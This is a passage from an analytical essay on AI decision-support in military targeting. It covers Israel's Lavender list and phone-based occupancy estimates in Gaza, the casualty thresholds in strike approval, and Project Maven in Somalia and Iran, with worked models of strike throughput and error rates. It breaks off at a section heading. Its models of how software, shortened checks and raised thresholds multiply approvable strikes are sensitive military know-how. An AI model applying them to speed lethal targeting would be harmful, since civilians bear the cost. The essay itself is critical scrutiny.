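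At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some units would confirm a man as a militant only if they heard him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, his being listed by Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

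A superior could overrule an analyst only if he could see what the analyst had done. A file that records a man as confirmed may not show whether someone listened to his conversations for an hour or just found his name in a database. The army's reply would be stronger if it had given examples of superiors overruling analysts.

The variation also helps reconcile the two investigations. Officers with general approval to skip a check could still carry it out, so a careful officer could have kept listening to calls while another unit worked through its list. Together, the accounts make it likely that several units accepted Lavender's listing as sufficient and that at least one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, but they don't show that every unit worked this way.

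Accounts differ on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One of Abraham's sources, E., said it took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If he is right, it ended at about the time the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists, and the 20-second check would have led to few strikes. But another source said the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks into the war, when its brigades entered Gaza. The Times's evidence also counts against E.'s account, because on 5 November the military leadership was still writing rules for strikes on low-ranked militants.

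At the other extreme, Abraham said in +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that, apart from the limit on civilian deaths, the check that a target was male was the only supervision for "many, many months". His own article only partly supports this. It appeared six months into the war, and his sources said that by then the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes. A period of several weeks to a few months fits most of the testimony.

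### Marked, tracked, approved, bombed

Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. This widely repeated figure is sometimes presented as a number of strikes. B. added that the total changed all the time, depending on where officers set the suspicion cut-off. The army denied having such a kill list.

Officers had to enter a man's name into a tracking system such as Where's Daddy? before they could learn that he had come home. In the first two weeks of the war they entered several thousand names, including those of members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said the lists later grew to tens of thousands of names and included everyone Lavender had marked. Relatively junior officers could add names, and one added about 1,200 on his own initiative.

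No source gives a total for the strikes that officers approved from these lists. One source said he had authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes of alleged junior operatives. B. checked dozens of names a day, which would add up to a similar number within a few weeks, but some of those names must have been ruled out later, for example because a house held too many people for the limit in force, or because the target lived in a high-rise and the army did not want to use an expensive precision bomb on a junior operative. Another source said that when a strike did not go ahead, officers immediately moved on to the next name, because "you have another 36,000 waiting".

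There is also no count of the bombings that resulted. B. said that they "took out thousands of people". The army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets of every kind in the first 35 days, so even if each target had been a name from Lavender, most of the 37,000 names could not have led to separate strikes in that time. A bombing did not necessarily kill the man on the list. Three sources had witnessed a case in which the army bombed a family's house and later found that the target was not there. They said that for junior suspects the army had stopped carrying out the post-strike assessment that used to establish who had died.

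The testimony supports the existence of a list of 37,000 names and an identity check quick enough for one officer to process dozens of names a day. It doesn't include the number of officers who did this work or the share of bombings that began with a Lavender rating, so nobody has shown that a handful of officers approved 37,000 strikes.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described a different list, a military intelligence database with 47,653 names of people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army confirmed that the database exists. Sources said that intelligence staff had compiled it from the groups' own internal documents and that the army regards it as the only authoritative count of militants killed. A name taken from a membership record is different evidence from a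 name that software picked out because of a man's phone habits, so the database should not be treated as a later version of Lavender's list.

### How far to trust anonymous officers

Repetition in the press can make this evidence look broader than it is. The Guardian published the Lavender story on the same day as +972, but it used accounts that +972 had shared, as Fortune (2024) noted. The Times did its own interviews and confirmed the limit of 20 through orders as well as testimony. Some of the same people may have spoken to both +972 and the Times, but readers can't check because neither can publish names.

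Abraham says that when he has only testimony for a claim, he wants at least three sources, often four or five, and has occasionally had 12. At the extremes, he says, some sources feel guilty about what they saw, while others see nothing wrong with it and are happy to talk. The second group are particularly valuable witnesses. In the Lavender investigation, an officer who defended the reliance on machine-made lists said it was not worth spending time checking a junior militant. He agreed with critics about what the army did but thought it was acceptable.

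The published testimony is still selective. Abraham's conversations can last six hours, most of what he hears is never published, and he says his investigations focus on exposing war crimes. An officer who spent October 2023 carefully rejecting bad targets would probably get little attention. Because officers are identified by initials, readers don't know which unit each served in or when, and so cannot tell whether two officers disagree about a rule or are describing different months. B. is the only source for several of the most quoted details, including the 20 seconds and the drop from 15 to five.

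In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *Naza*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military term for expected civilian deaths. According to Screen Daily, it contains interviews with 24 intelligence officers and soldiers. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reported that the film portrays mass civilian deaths as a routine part of targeting decisions. The following month the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published soldiers' accounts of strikes that officers could carry out without senior approval despite expecting harm to 20 civilians. *From "Naza" to the Strike Rooms* (Palestinian Information Center, 2026), a summary by a partisan Arabic-language outlet, adds that the army bombed some buildings without evacuating them so that the target could not escape. The Haaretz report corroborates the limit more strongly than the film does because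 it comes from a separate newsroom.

The army told The Jerusalem Post that highly trained people make its targeting decisions, and the newspaper reported that senior officers were frustrated that the filmmakers had not shown them the film (*IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*). Grobman (2026) argues in *NAZA’s allegation of a system* that the film treats a partial view of the targeting chain as the whole, and that intelligence and harm estimates were only inputs to a commander's decision.

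This is a fair warning about the accounts of intelligence officers, who may not know what a commander or a lawyer did with their file. It applies less to the Times's reporting, whose sources included people who approved and carried out strikes. It doesn't weaken the evidence from the orders of 7 and 8 October 2023, which applied to the officers who made the decisions. If commanders routinely turned down strikes that fell within the limit, the army could support Grobman's case by publishing how many they rejected.

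## How a threshold speeds approval, worked through in numbers

Israeli officers say the army had a long target list, a short identity check and a high casualty threshold in the same weeks of the war. A simple model shows why an army that wanted many more strikes would need all three. Its numbers are invented because no army has published the real ones.

Suppose every strike goes through four steps. Someone nominates a target, someone checks who he is, someone approves the expected harm, and an aircraft drops a bomb. If each step can handle only so many cases a day, then:

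strikes per day = the smallest of the four daily capacities

| Change | Nominations | Identity checks | Harm approvals | Munitions | Strikes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 10 |
| Software supplies names | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| Staff cut the check to a tenth of its length | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Commanders raise the casualty threshold | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 400 | 400 |

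At the starting point, analysts finish ten files a day, so commanders get ten strikes however far they raise the casualty threshold. Once the software and the shorter check are in place, raising the threshold quadruples the number of strikes. It is hard to say how much of the total increase the software caused, because the software alone takes the army from 10 strikes to 50, but the shorter check and higher threshold add no strikes without it.

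### Where the slow step moved

The reported figures for Gaza fit this pattern fairly well. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, told an interviewer that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year there. In the 2021 war, he said, the new system produced 100 a day. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day and had nothing of military value left to hit after ten days in 2021, or three weeks in 2014. In 2023 it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day. (Many of these were buildings or tunnels, so the figure says little about lists of people.)

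At that pace, the air force used up much of its vetted target list within days, according to eleven officers and officials who spoke to Kingsley's team. Five officers said that superiors then encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. A soldier in the army's target-production centre similarly told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated.

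Eventually the supply of munitions probably limited the pace of strikes, at least on junior suspects. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks. One bomb for each of the 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak would have used more than that, before any strikes on rocket launchers or tunnels. Two officers told the Times that by November the air force was also running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. This supports the source who told Abraham that the army stopped bombing junior suspects mainly to save bombs.

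### What the 20-second check saved

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers on eight-hour shifts could finish in three days. At one hour each, the review takes 37,000 hours, and the same officers would need more than 460 working days.

The short check explains only part of the time saved in this comparison. B., the officer who described it, said he checked dozens of names a day. If he checked 40, the checks took him 13 minutes. He could have spent ten minutes on each name and still finished within a seven-hour shift. Presumably he spent most of his day on other tasks, such as finding out where the men were. The army saved far more time because he and his colleagues no longer gathered evidence about each man or weighed whether killing him was worth the deaths of the people around him.

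In a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald, soldiers gave a wider range of times, saying that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One person familiar with the work thought this reduction was acceptable in wartime, but said that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work".

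These figures give a rough idea of whether proper checks would have delayed the bombing. If a third of the 300 were on duty at any time, they worked a total of 2,400 hours a day. A fifth of that time would have covered 480 one-hour checks, slightly more than the number of targets the army was attacking each day. The real capacity was surely lower, because analysts would have spent some of those hours on names they then rejected, few of them may have spoken enough Arabic, and suspects would not always have been on the phone when an analyst was ready to listen. Even so, one-hour checks may have been feasible, at least for the men the army had enough bombs to attack.

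RUSI concluded that the Israeli army's use of these tools had been more about speed than accuracy. The US army has also used software to reduce staffing. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 20 people in its 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two handled similar numbers of targets, the corps had about a hundredth of the staff time per target. Software can make up for much of that by finding and sorting information, but the comparison doesn't show how carefully the 20 people reviewed what it found.

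### The threshold as a filter

Let N(c) be the number of files with an estimate of c or fewer civilian deaths. An officer with a threshold of c can approve these files without asking anyone.

A hypothetical list has 1,000 files, each with an estimate of civilian casualties. The estimate is 5 or less in 200 files (average 3), 6 to 10 in 400 (average 8), 11 to 15 in 200 (average 13), 16 to 20 in 100 (average 18) and above 20 in the last 100.

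| Casualty threshold | Files an officer can approve, N(c) | Files above the threshold | Expected civilian deaths if every approvable strike goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| 10 | 600 | 400 | 3,800 |
| 15 | 800 | 200 | 6,400 |
| 20 | 900 | 100 | 8,200 |

If a senior commander needs half an hour for each referral, he spends 400 hours on referrals at a threshold of five and 50 hours at a threshold of 20. How many more files can be approved without referral depends on household size. Most families in this example fall between six and ten, so raising the threshold from five to ten triples the number of approvable files. That would explain why B. found a limit of five so obstructive.

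Raising the threshold from five to 20 multiplies the number of approvable files by four and a half and expected deaths by almost fourteen, because each step adds houses that are more crowded. The first 200 strikes are expected to kill three civilians each, and the last 100 are expected to kill 18 each. If the men on the list are all junior suspects, each strike brings about the same military advantage, but an officer who relies on the threshold alone will approve the last strike as readily as the first.

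The length of the list depends on the suspicion cut-off, which officers also set, according to Human Rights Watch. Suppose a commander with a threshold of 10 has 600 approvable files and wants 900. He can raise the threshold to 20, or he can lower the suspicion cut-off until the list has 1,500 names, of which 900 will be approvable if the added households resemble those already on the list.

The lower cut-off brings the estimate of civilian deaths down from 8,200 to 5,700, but it also adds 300 targets that the software was less sure about. If 40 per cent of them are in fact civilians, the army will kill 120 innocent men whom the estimate counts as targets, along with some 760 people near them.

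Officers lowered the cut-off in Gaza when they ran short of targets. B. told Abraham that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to select police officers and civil defence workers as targets, though in his view they did not really endanger soldiers.

### How many names were wrong

If the 90 per cent accuracy that the army reportedly found in its sample held for all 37,000 people on Lavender's list, 3,700 of them had no affiliation with Hamas. Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher, likewise infers in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

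If the army checked 300 names, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87 to 93 per cent:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 300) = 0.90 ± 0.034

For a list of 37,000, that means about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. A larger sample would narrow this range but would not help with the other problems.

The result would not carry over to a lower cut-off, and the same issue arises wherever people let software accept cases above a certain score. *BatteryLake* (2026), a paper about curating data on ageing batteries, gives the general rule that the errors that get through, as a share of all cases, equal the share accepted automatically multiplied by the error rate among them. The paper reports the error rate for every possible cut-off, because a single figure can't show how the rate changes when the cut-off moves. The Israeli sample, as the sources describe it, gave a single figure. Suppose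 the army lowered the cut-off and added 10,000 names, of which 60 per cent were right. The list would grow by about a quarter, while the number of wrong names would more than double, from 3,700 to 7,700.

Accuracy could also fall while the cut-off stayed the same. People familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that frequent changes of address or phone number could raise a person's score. In peacetime this may be a useful sign that someone is hiding. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza, most of its population, and one of Abraham's sources said people there changed phones all the time. Unless the developers corrected for this, displaced civilians would have scored more like fighters.

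The way the developers apparently trained the software also makes errors hard to detect. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". The developers give the program data on known militants and on a much larger set of people about whom they have no confirmed information. Some of the people who resemble the militants will be undiscovered fighters, and others will be civilians with similar habits. No one can tell the two apart from the training data, so someone has to investigate a sample by hand.

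A small error rate among civilians is enough to make such a list unreliable, because civilians far outnumber fighters. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents. If 3,700 civilians were on the list, the software had wrongly marked only about one civilian in 600. A developer could truthfully report that it was right about more than 99.8 per cent of civilians.

A person who correctly matches a classifier's criteria could still be a civilian. Opinio Juris gives the example of a classifier that looks for men of fighting age with a connection to anyone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus.

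After the general approval, the only remaining check for junior suspects was whether the target was male. If one in ten of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to a woman, this check would remove 370 and leave 3,330, and no later step would catch those errors. The check would not reliably exclude teenage boys either. One source told Abraham that Lavender had marked some minors because being over 17 was not a condition.

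Misidentifying a target also undermines the approval of civilian harm. Suppose 100 strikes are each estimated to kill five civilians besides the target, for a total of 500. If ten of the targets are themselves civilians, the expected total is 510. That difference of ten understates the error, because all 60 deaths expected in those ten strikes would bring no military advantage. A lower casualty threshold would prevent them only by blocking the strikes altogether.

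### Counting people by their phones

Israeli intelligence officers had good ways to find out who was in a house. Some hacked the target's phone and listened to the conversations around it. Officers could also try to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building, which might take more than an hour. Seven soldiers and officials told Kingsley's team that officers often lacked the time or resources for such work, particularly with low-ranking suspects early in the war.

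Instead, officers routinely worked from an estimate for the whole neighbourhood, as 17 soldiers and officials described. The army had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with the level before the war. Officers took the result as the share of residents who were still there, and assumed that people had left each building at the same rate:

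estimated occupants = pre-war residents × (phone use now ÷ phone use before the war)

This method should have been more precise than the American one, because it started from the residents of a particular house rather than from a table of how densely people occupy each type of building. But its formula could produce fractions of a person, and Abraham's sources said that the army no longer watched houses to check the estimates, as it had in earlier operations.

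The figures for pre-war residents may also have been inaccurate. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data on the 620 blocks in the source code of the Israeli army's evacuation website, where the army had apparently published it by mistake. The data included a running count of attacks on each block, and population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army had used the data.

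A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to use a version of the method in a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program showed a green light if a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, and the case could then go to a commander for a decision. A percentage is a strange basis for this because it allows more people inside a larger building. A house with eight residents would get a green light with two people inside, and a tower block with 200 would get one with 50.

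Most faults in the data push the estimate down. When a battery runs out or a tower loses power, the phone disappears from the count and its owner seems to have left. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and Gaza's only power station had run out of fuel. The soldier also objected that children don't have phones. This matters less if officers compare current phone use with prewar use, since the children had no phones then either. Phones can also appear to be in a neighbouring sector, which makes the estimate for one sector too low and the other too high.

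A deeper problem is that even an accurate neighbourhood average can underestimate how many civilians are in the houses the army attacks. In a hypothetical neighbourhood, 100 houses are each home to a listed man and ten relatives, and half of these families leave, each moving together. The phone data correctly show that half the people have gone, so officers estimate five relatives in each house, which is the correct average across all 100. But the army attacks a house when it learns that the man is at home, and his ten relatives are then at home too. With a threshold of five, officers could approve every strike, and each would kill up to twice as many civilians as they had estimated.

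The formula would overcount civilians if fighters sent their families to safety and stayed behind alone. The undercount would be larger if the families who stayed took in relatives, as the Malaka family did. Sixteen of them lived in a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City before the war. The army struck the house on 16 November 2023, in an attack that it said was aimed at a tunnel. Two brothers who survived said that 52 people were inside, and they counted at least 42 dead. Kingsley's team reckoned that the formula would have suggested only a handful of civilians remained, because most of the neighbourhood had left. A more careful officer who traced phones might have done no better, because Gaza had lost its phone network several hours earlier.

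An estimate that is too low has the same effect as a higher threshold. If the true number of people is usually twice the estimate, a limit of 20 allows strikes that endanger 40. Before the war, officers who did the full surveillance often worked with a limit of zero or five. Raising the limit and reducing surveillance therefore together multiplied the number of people a strike could endanger, but the written orders record only the higher limit.

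Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force bombed a house to kill a money changer, seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was and who was with him. He was no longer there, and the strike killed two women. A source told Abraham about a similar case, in which a man was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he and his family had moved out, but two other families with children were inside.

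From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly wrong assessments. Analysts in the Israeli air force urged colleagues to use drones more often to look for civilians. According to internal assessments that the Times describes, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks.

The army had also largely stopped collecting the information it needed to correct the model. Eleven officers said that the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, and for junior suspects it had dropped the post-strike assessment altogether. If an officer approved a strike with an estimate of five and 12 people died, the file would contain no reason to double-check the next estimate of five.

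The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. Some of the tools may have done so. The software could also draw on drone footage, and even a crude live estimate is better than assuming that nobody has moved since the war began. But the army did not answer the Times's questions about this model, and it seldom measured the results it claimed.

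Israeli intelligence can find out much more about who is near a target when the list is shorter. The Spokesman-Review carried an account of the killing of Ahmad Turmus in Israel's campaign against Hezbollah in Lebanon. According to his family, a caller asked him whether he wanted to die with the people around him or alone, and he answered "Alone". Nobody could call everyone on a list of tens of thousands this way.

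### A limit per strike and a limit per day

At 430 strikes a day, a limit of 20 expected civilian deaths per strike would permit up to 8,600 a day. Actual deaths were far lower because many targets were empty or had few people nearby.

The short-lived cap of 500 endangered civilians a day was far tighter. At the average pace of strikes in the first 35 days, it would have allowed little more than one expected death per strike.

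A cap on total expected deaths makes commanders choose between targets. In the invented list above, 500 expected deaths would cover 166 of the strikes that cost three lives each, or 27 of those that cost 18. To get the most from this allowance, a commander would rank targets by their military value per expected death. He would reject a strike on a junior suspect in a crowded building, even if it fell within the per-strike limit, because it would use up the allowance for several better targets. Under a per-strike limit alone, approving that strike would leave him with fewer bombs but would not otherwise restrict which strikes he could approve.

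A daily cap would at least have made somebody add up the estimated civilian casualties for the day, but it would not have solved the other problems. It relies on the same estimates, so if these are half the true figure, a cap of 500 allows 1,000 casualties. Commanders may also feel free to use up any remaining allowance at the end of the day.

### The case for a fixed number

There are reasonable arguments for fixing a limit in advance. On 7 October, if an officer had to telephone a general before hitting a rocket crew, the crew might have escaped and its rockets might have killed the people they were aimed at. A common limit also makes officers more consistent. Without one, a cautious captain might accept only two civilian deaths for a target where another captain would accept 15.

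A casualty limit may also restrain people who are angry. Five senior officers told the Times that the mood in the army was "harbu darbu", slang for attacking an enemy without restraint. B., who had lost people on 7 October, told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He was defending the software, but the same argument applies to a limit on casualties. An officer who is willing to kill 50 people to get one man cannot do so on his own authority if the limit is 20.

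The argument for speed is strongest when a target is about to attack or disappear. A junior suspect asleep at home is usually about to do neither, and if officers need a day to find out who else is in the house, he may well come home again the next night. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, an American policy group, told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. One of the officers who bombed junior suspects called them "garbage targets", and Misztal's argument would justify those strikes only if the deaths helped end the war sooner.

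Consistency is worth having only if every unit estimates civilian casualties in the same way. Two units with a limit of 20 were not applying the same standard if one traced the residents' phones and the other multiplied an old register by a neighbourhood average. The limit also has to vary with the value of the target, or officers have to keep weighing that value even when the estimate is below the limit. Otherwise they will consistently accept as many civilian casualties for a lookout as for a battalion commander.

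A limit can restrain a furious officer only if calmer people chose it. Israel had such a limit before the war, but its military leaders replaced it about seven hours after the attack began, on the worst day in the army's history. Mid-ranking officers were still working under the new limit four weeks later.

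## What strike and casualty records show

If the arithmetic is right, looser rules and faster target lists should have raised both the number of targets Israel attacked each day and the number of people killed in each attack. The Gaza records show signs of both increases. But the army changed several of its bombing rules during the same weeks, so it is hard to say how much of the rise any single change explains. American records from Somalia and Iran have a similar weakness.

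### Targets per day in three Gaza wars

| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | about 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

In the first five weeks of the 2023 war, Israel attacked targets at about three times its 2021 rate and roughly four times its 2014 rate. The comparison with 2014 is a little unfair because the 2014 rate is an average over the whole war, including truces, while the 2023 rate covers only the opening weeks.

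The 2021 figures are the most informative about software, because the army was already using it to propose targets but attacked them at most a third faster than in 2014. The tripling came later, when the army also had a casualty threshold of 20 and permission to bomb the homes of junior fighters.

This is some evidence that software alone did not cause the jump, and it fits the model in which a longer target list adds few strikes until someone also loosens the later steps. The evidence isn't strong, because the 2021 campaign lasted 11 days and had narrower aims, and the software may have improved over the next two years.

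### Strikes that killed 15 people or more

Airwars documented 136 strikes in Gaza in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Kingsley reported that this was almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere in the world.

The war took up 25 days of that month, so Israel carried out more than five such strikes a day. Together, the 136 strikes killed at least 2,040 people. At 429 targets a day, the army would have attacked about 10,700 targets in those 25 days, so these strikes would have made up just over 1 per cent of the total. The other attacks killed fewer people, or killed people whose deaths Airwars could not tie to a particular strike.

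The count fits what the officers said about their orders. If the pre-war limits of zero or five had still applied, five strikes a day with 15 or more deaths would have required either frequent special permissions or casualty estimates that were far too low. With a limit of 20, mid-ranking officers could have approved many of these strikes themselves.

A strike's death toll doesn't show how many deaths the approving officer expected. An officer who approved a strike that killed 15 people may have been given an estimate of 18, or of two. The 15 may also include fighters, who don't count toward the casualty threshold.

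The attack on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 is one of two incidents that Airwars links to Kingsley's article. Airwars puts the toll at 126 to 143 civilians, 68 of them children, and 12 to 24 fighters. The civilian toll is at least six times the limit for a mid-ranking officer, but it doesn't show whether a senior commander accepted a very high estimate of civilian deaths or the estimate was far too low.

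Some tolls are uncertain. Airwars reports 55 to 150 civilian deaths from the other linked incident, the strikes on a compound in al-Mawasi on 13 July 2024. The lower figure includes only civilians it could identify. Even a researcher who had the army's estimate for that attack could not tell whether it was roughly right or three times too low.

### Why the Gaza data can't separate the causes

The death toll from bombing is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of deaths per strike. A higher casualty threshold raises both. A wider definition of a target and a longer software-generated target list mainly add strikes. Heavier bombs and fewer warnings kill more people per strike without much changing the number of strikes.

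If deaths per strike tripled from one war to the next, the cause could be the higher casualty threshold, bombs that also destroy the house next door, or the end of the warning shots that used to empty a building. Each would increase the number of families killed in residential blocks. Comparing months or wars could separate these causes only if the army had changed one thing at a time, but the order of 7 October 2023 raised the threshold, widened the range of targets and made warning shots optional all at once.

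The order of 5 November halved the limit for low-ranked militants from 20 to 10, but any fall in deaths per strike after that date could also reflect other changes. By then, Israeli brigades had entered Gaza, much of the population had fled south and the air force was running short of guidance kits.

The army's target files would allow a much better test, since they contain the estimates of civilian deaths. If the threshold mattered, strikes on low-ranked men with an estimate of 11 to 20 should have dropped almost immediately after 5 November, while those with an estimate of 10 or fewer continued as before. A shortage of bombs would have reduced both kinds of strike. Outside researchers can't run this test, because they know how many people died but not how many the officer expected to die.

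A test of the software would instead compare how often strikes killed a fighter when Lavender had nominated the target and when analysts had found him by hand in the same week. Even the army may not be able to make this comparison, because it lacks post-strike assessments for junior suspects.

The share of fighters among the dead also does not show what civilian-casualty limit the army applied to each strike. The Israeli military intelligence database of named fighters implied that at least 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians, or about five civilians for each fighter. That ratio includes deaths from ground fighting as well as bombing, and it averages strikes that killed a fighter and 20 neighbours with strikes that killed no fighter. It also depends on how many of the dead the army could match to a name, because a fighter missing from the database would count as a civilian.

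The ratio is evidence of how well the whole system worked. It is hard to reconcile with claims that precise intelligence kept civilian deaths low, whichever step was at fault.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

The United States has its own target-finding software, and Airwars has tried to measure what happened to civilians after the software was introduced. Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to train algorithms to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

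*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, examines strikes in Somalia. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the programme came out in 2026, the military introduced Maven there in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. Airwars has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia going back to 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after. The results in the table come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of The Intercept's version, except for the last row, which is calculated from them.

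| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

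The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With samples this small, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is wide:

(0.20 − 0.14) ± 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 64 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 153) = 0.06 ± 0.11

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 17.

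The Intercept acknowledges a larger problem with the design. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, which is close to a casualty threshold of zero. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. One would expect the looser rules and the lower-level approval each to increase strikes, even without new software.

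Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't would help, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. According to The Intercept, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The study is more useful for challenging the claim that Maven protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the Somali figures show no sign of such a benefit. People who say a tool protects civilians ought to have some evidence that it does, though the data can't rule out that even more civilians would have died without Maven.

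The early software may not have been accurate enough for the task. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first Maven models correctly detected objects less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's higher-profile wars.

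The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that US Africa Command had tracked seven reports of American and allied attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. The United States did not publicly acknowledge harming any civilians in Somalia that year.

The software's role is clearer in a 2019 attack in Syria. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Shabibi writes, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat, who says he was travelling home from work, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim.

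This attack would probably not have happened without Maven, because nobody had seen the vehicle before the program found it. But a person judged that the vehicle was a threat, which is easy to overlook when people say that an AI "picked" a target.

### Maven in the war on Iran

By 2026 the name Maven usually meant the Maven Smart System, a Palantir decision-support platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000.

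The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus that cites Reuters, reports 13,500 American strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them.

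Thirteen thousand targets in a month in Iran is about 430 a day, almost exactly the Israeli rate in Gaza in 2023. The match is probably a coincidence. Iran is a far larger country with a conventional army, navy and missile force, so attackers could find many more targets without attacking individual men in their homes. The two counts may also use different units. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an Israeli official counted more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets in Iran, so a count of strikes can be much higher than a count of targets.

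"Supported" can also describe very different degrees of reliance on Maven. An officer who used the platform only to check a map and another who accepted its ranked target list unread would both have carried out a strike with Maven's support. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), published in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. It adds that Maven and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, suggested coordinates and ranked targets. The New York Times (2026) described a more limited role for Claude, saying it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

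Nearly every American strike in Iran used the system, so researchers have almost no strikes without it for comparison. This makes its effect as hard to work out as in Somalia, where researchers don't know which strikes used the software.

Officials and reporters agree that Maven saves time. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the software was mainly meant to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused the pace of strikes with military success.

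The 18th Airborne Corps's figure of 20 people doing the work of more than 2,000 doesn't show how many people checked the first thousand targets in Iran, or how long they spent on each. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

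### Fewer people to look for civilians

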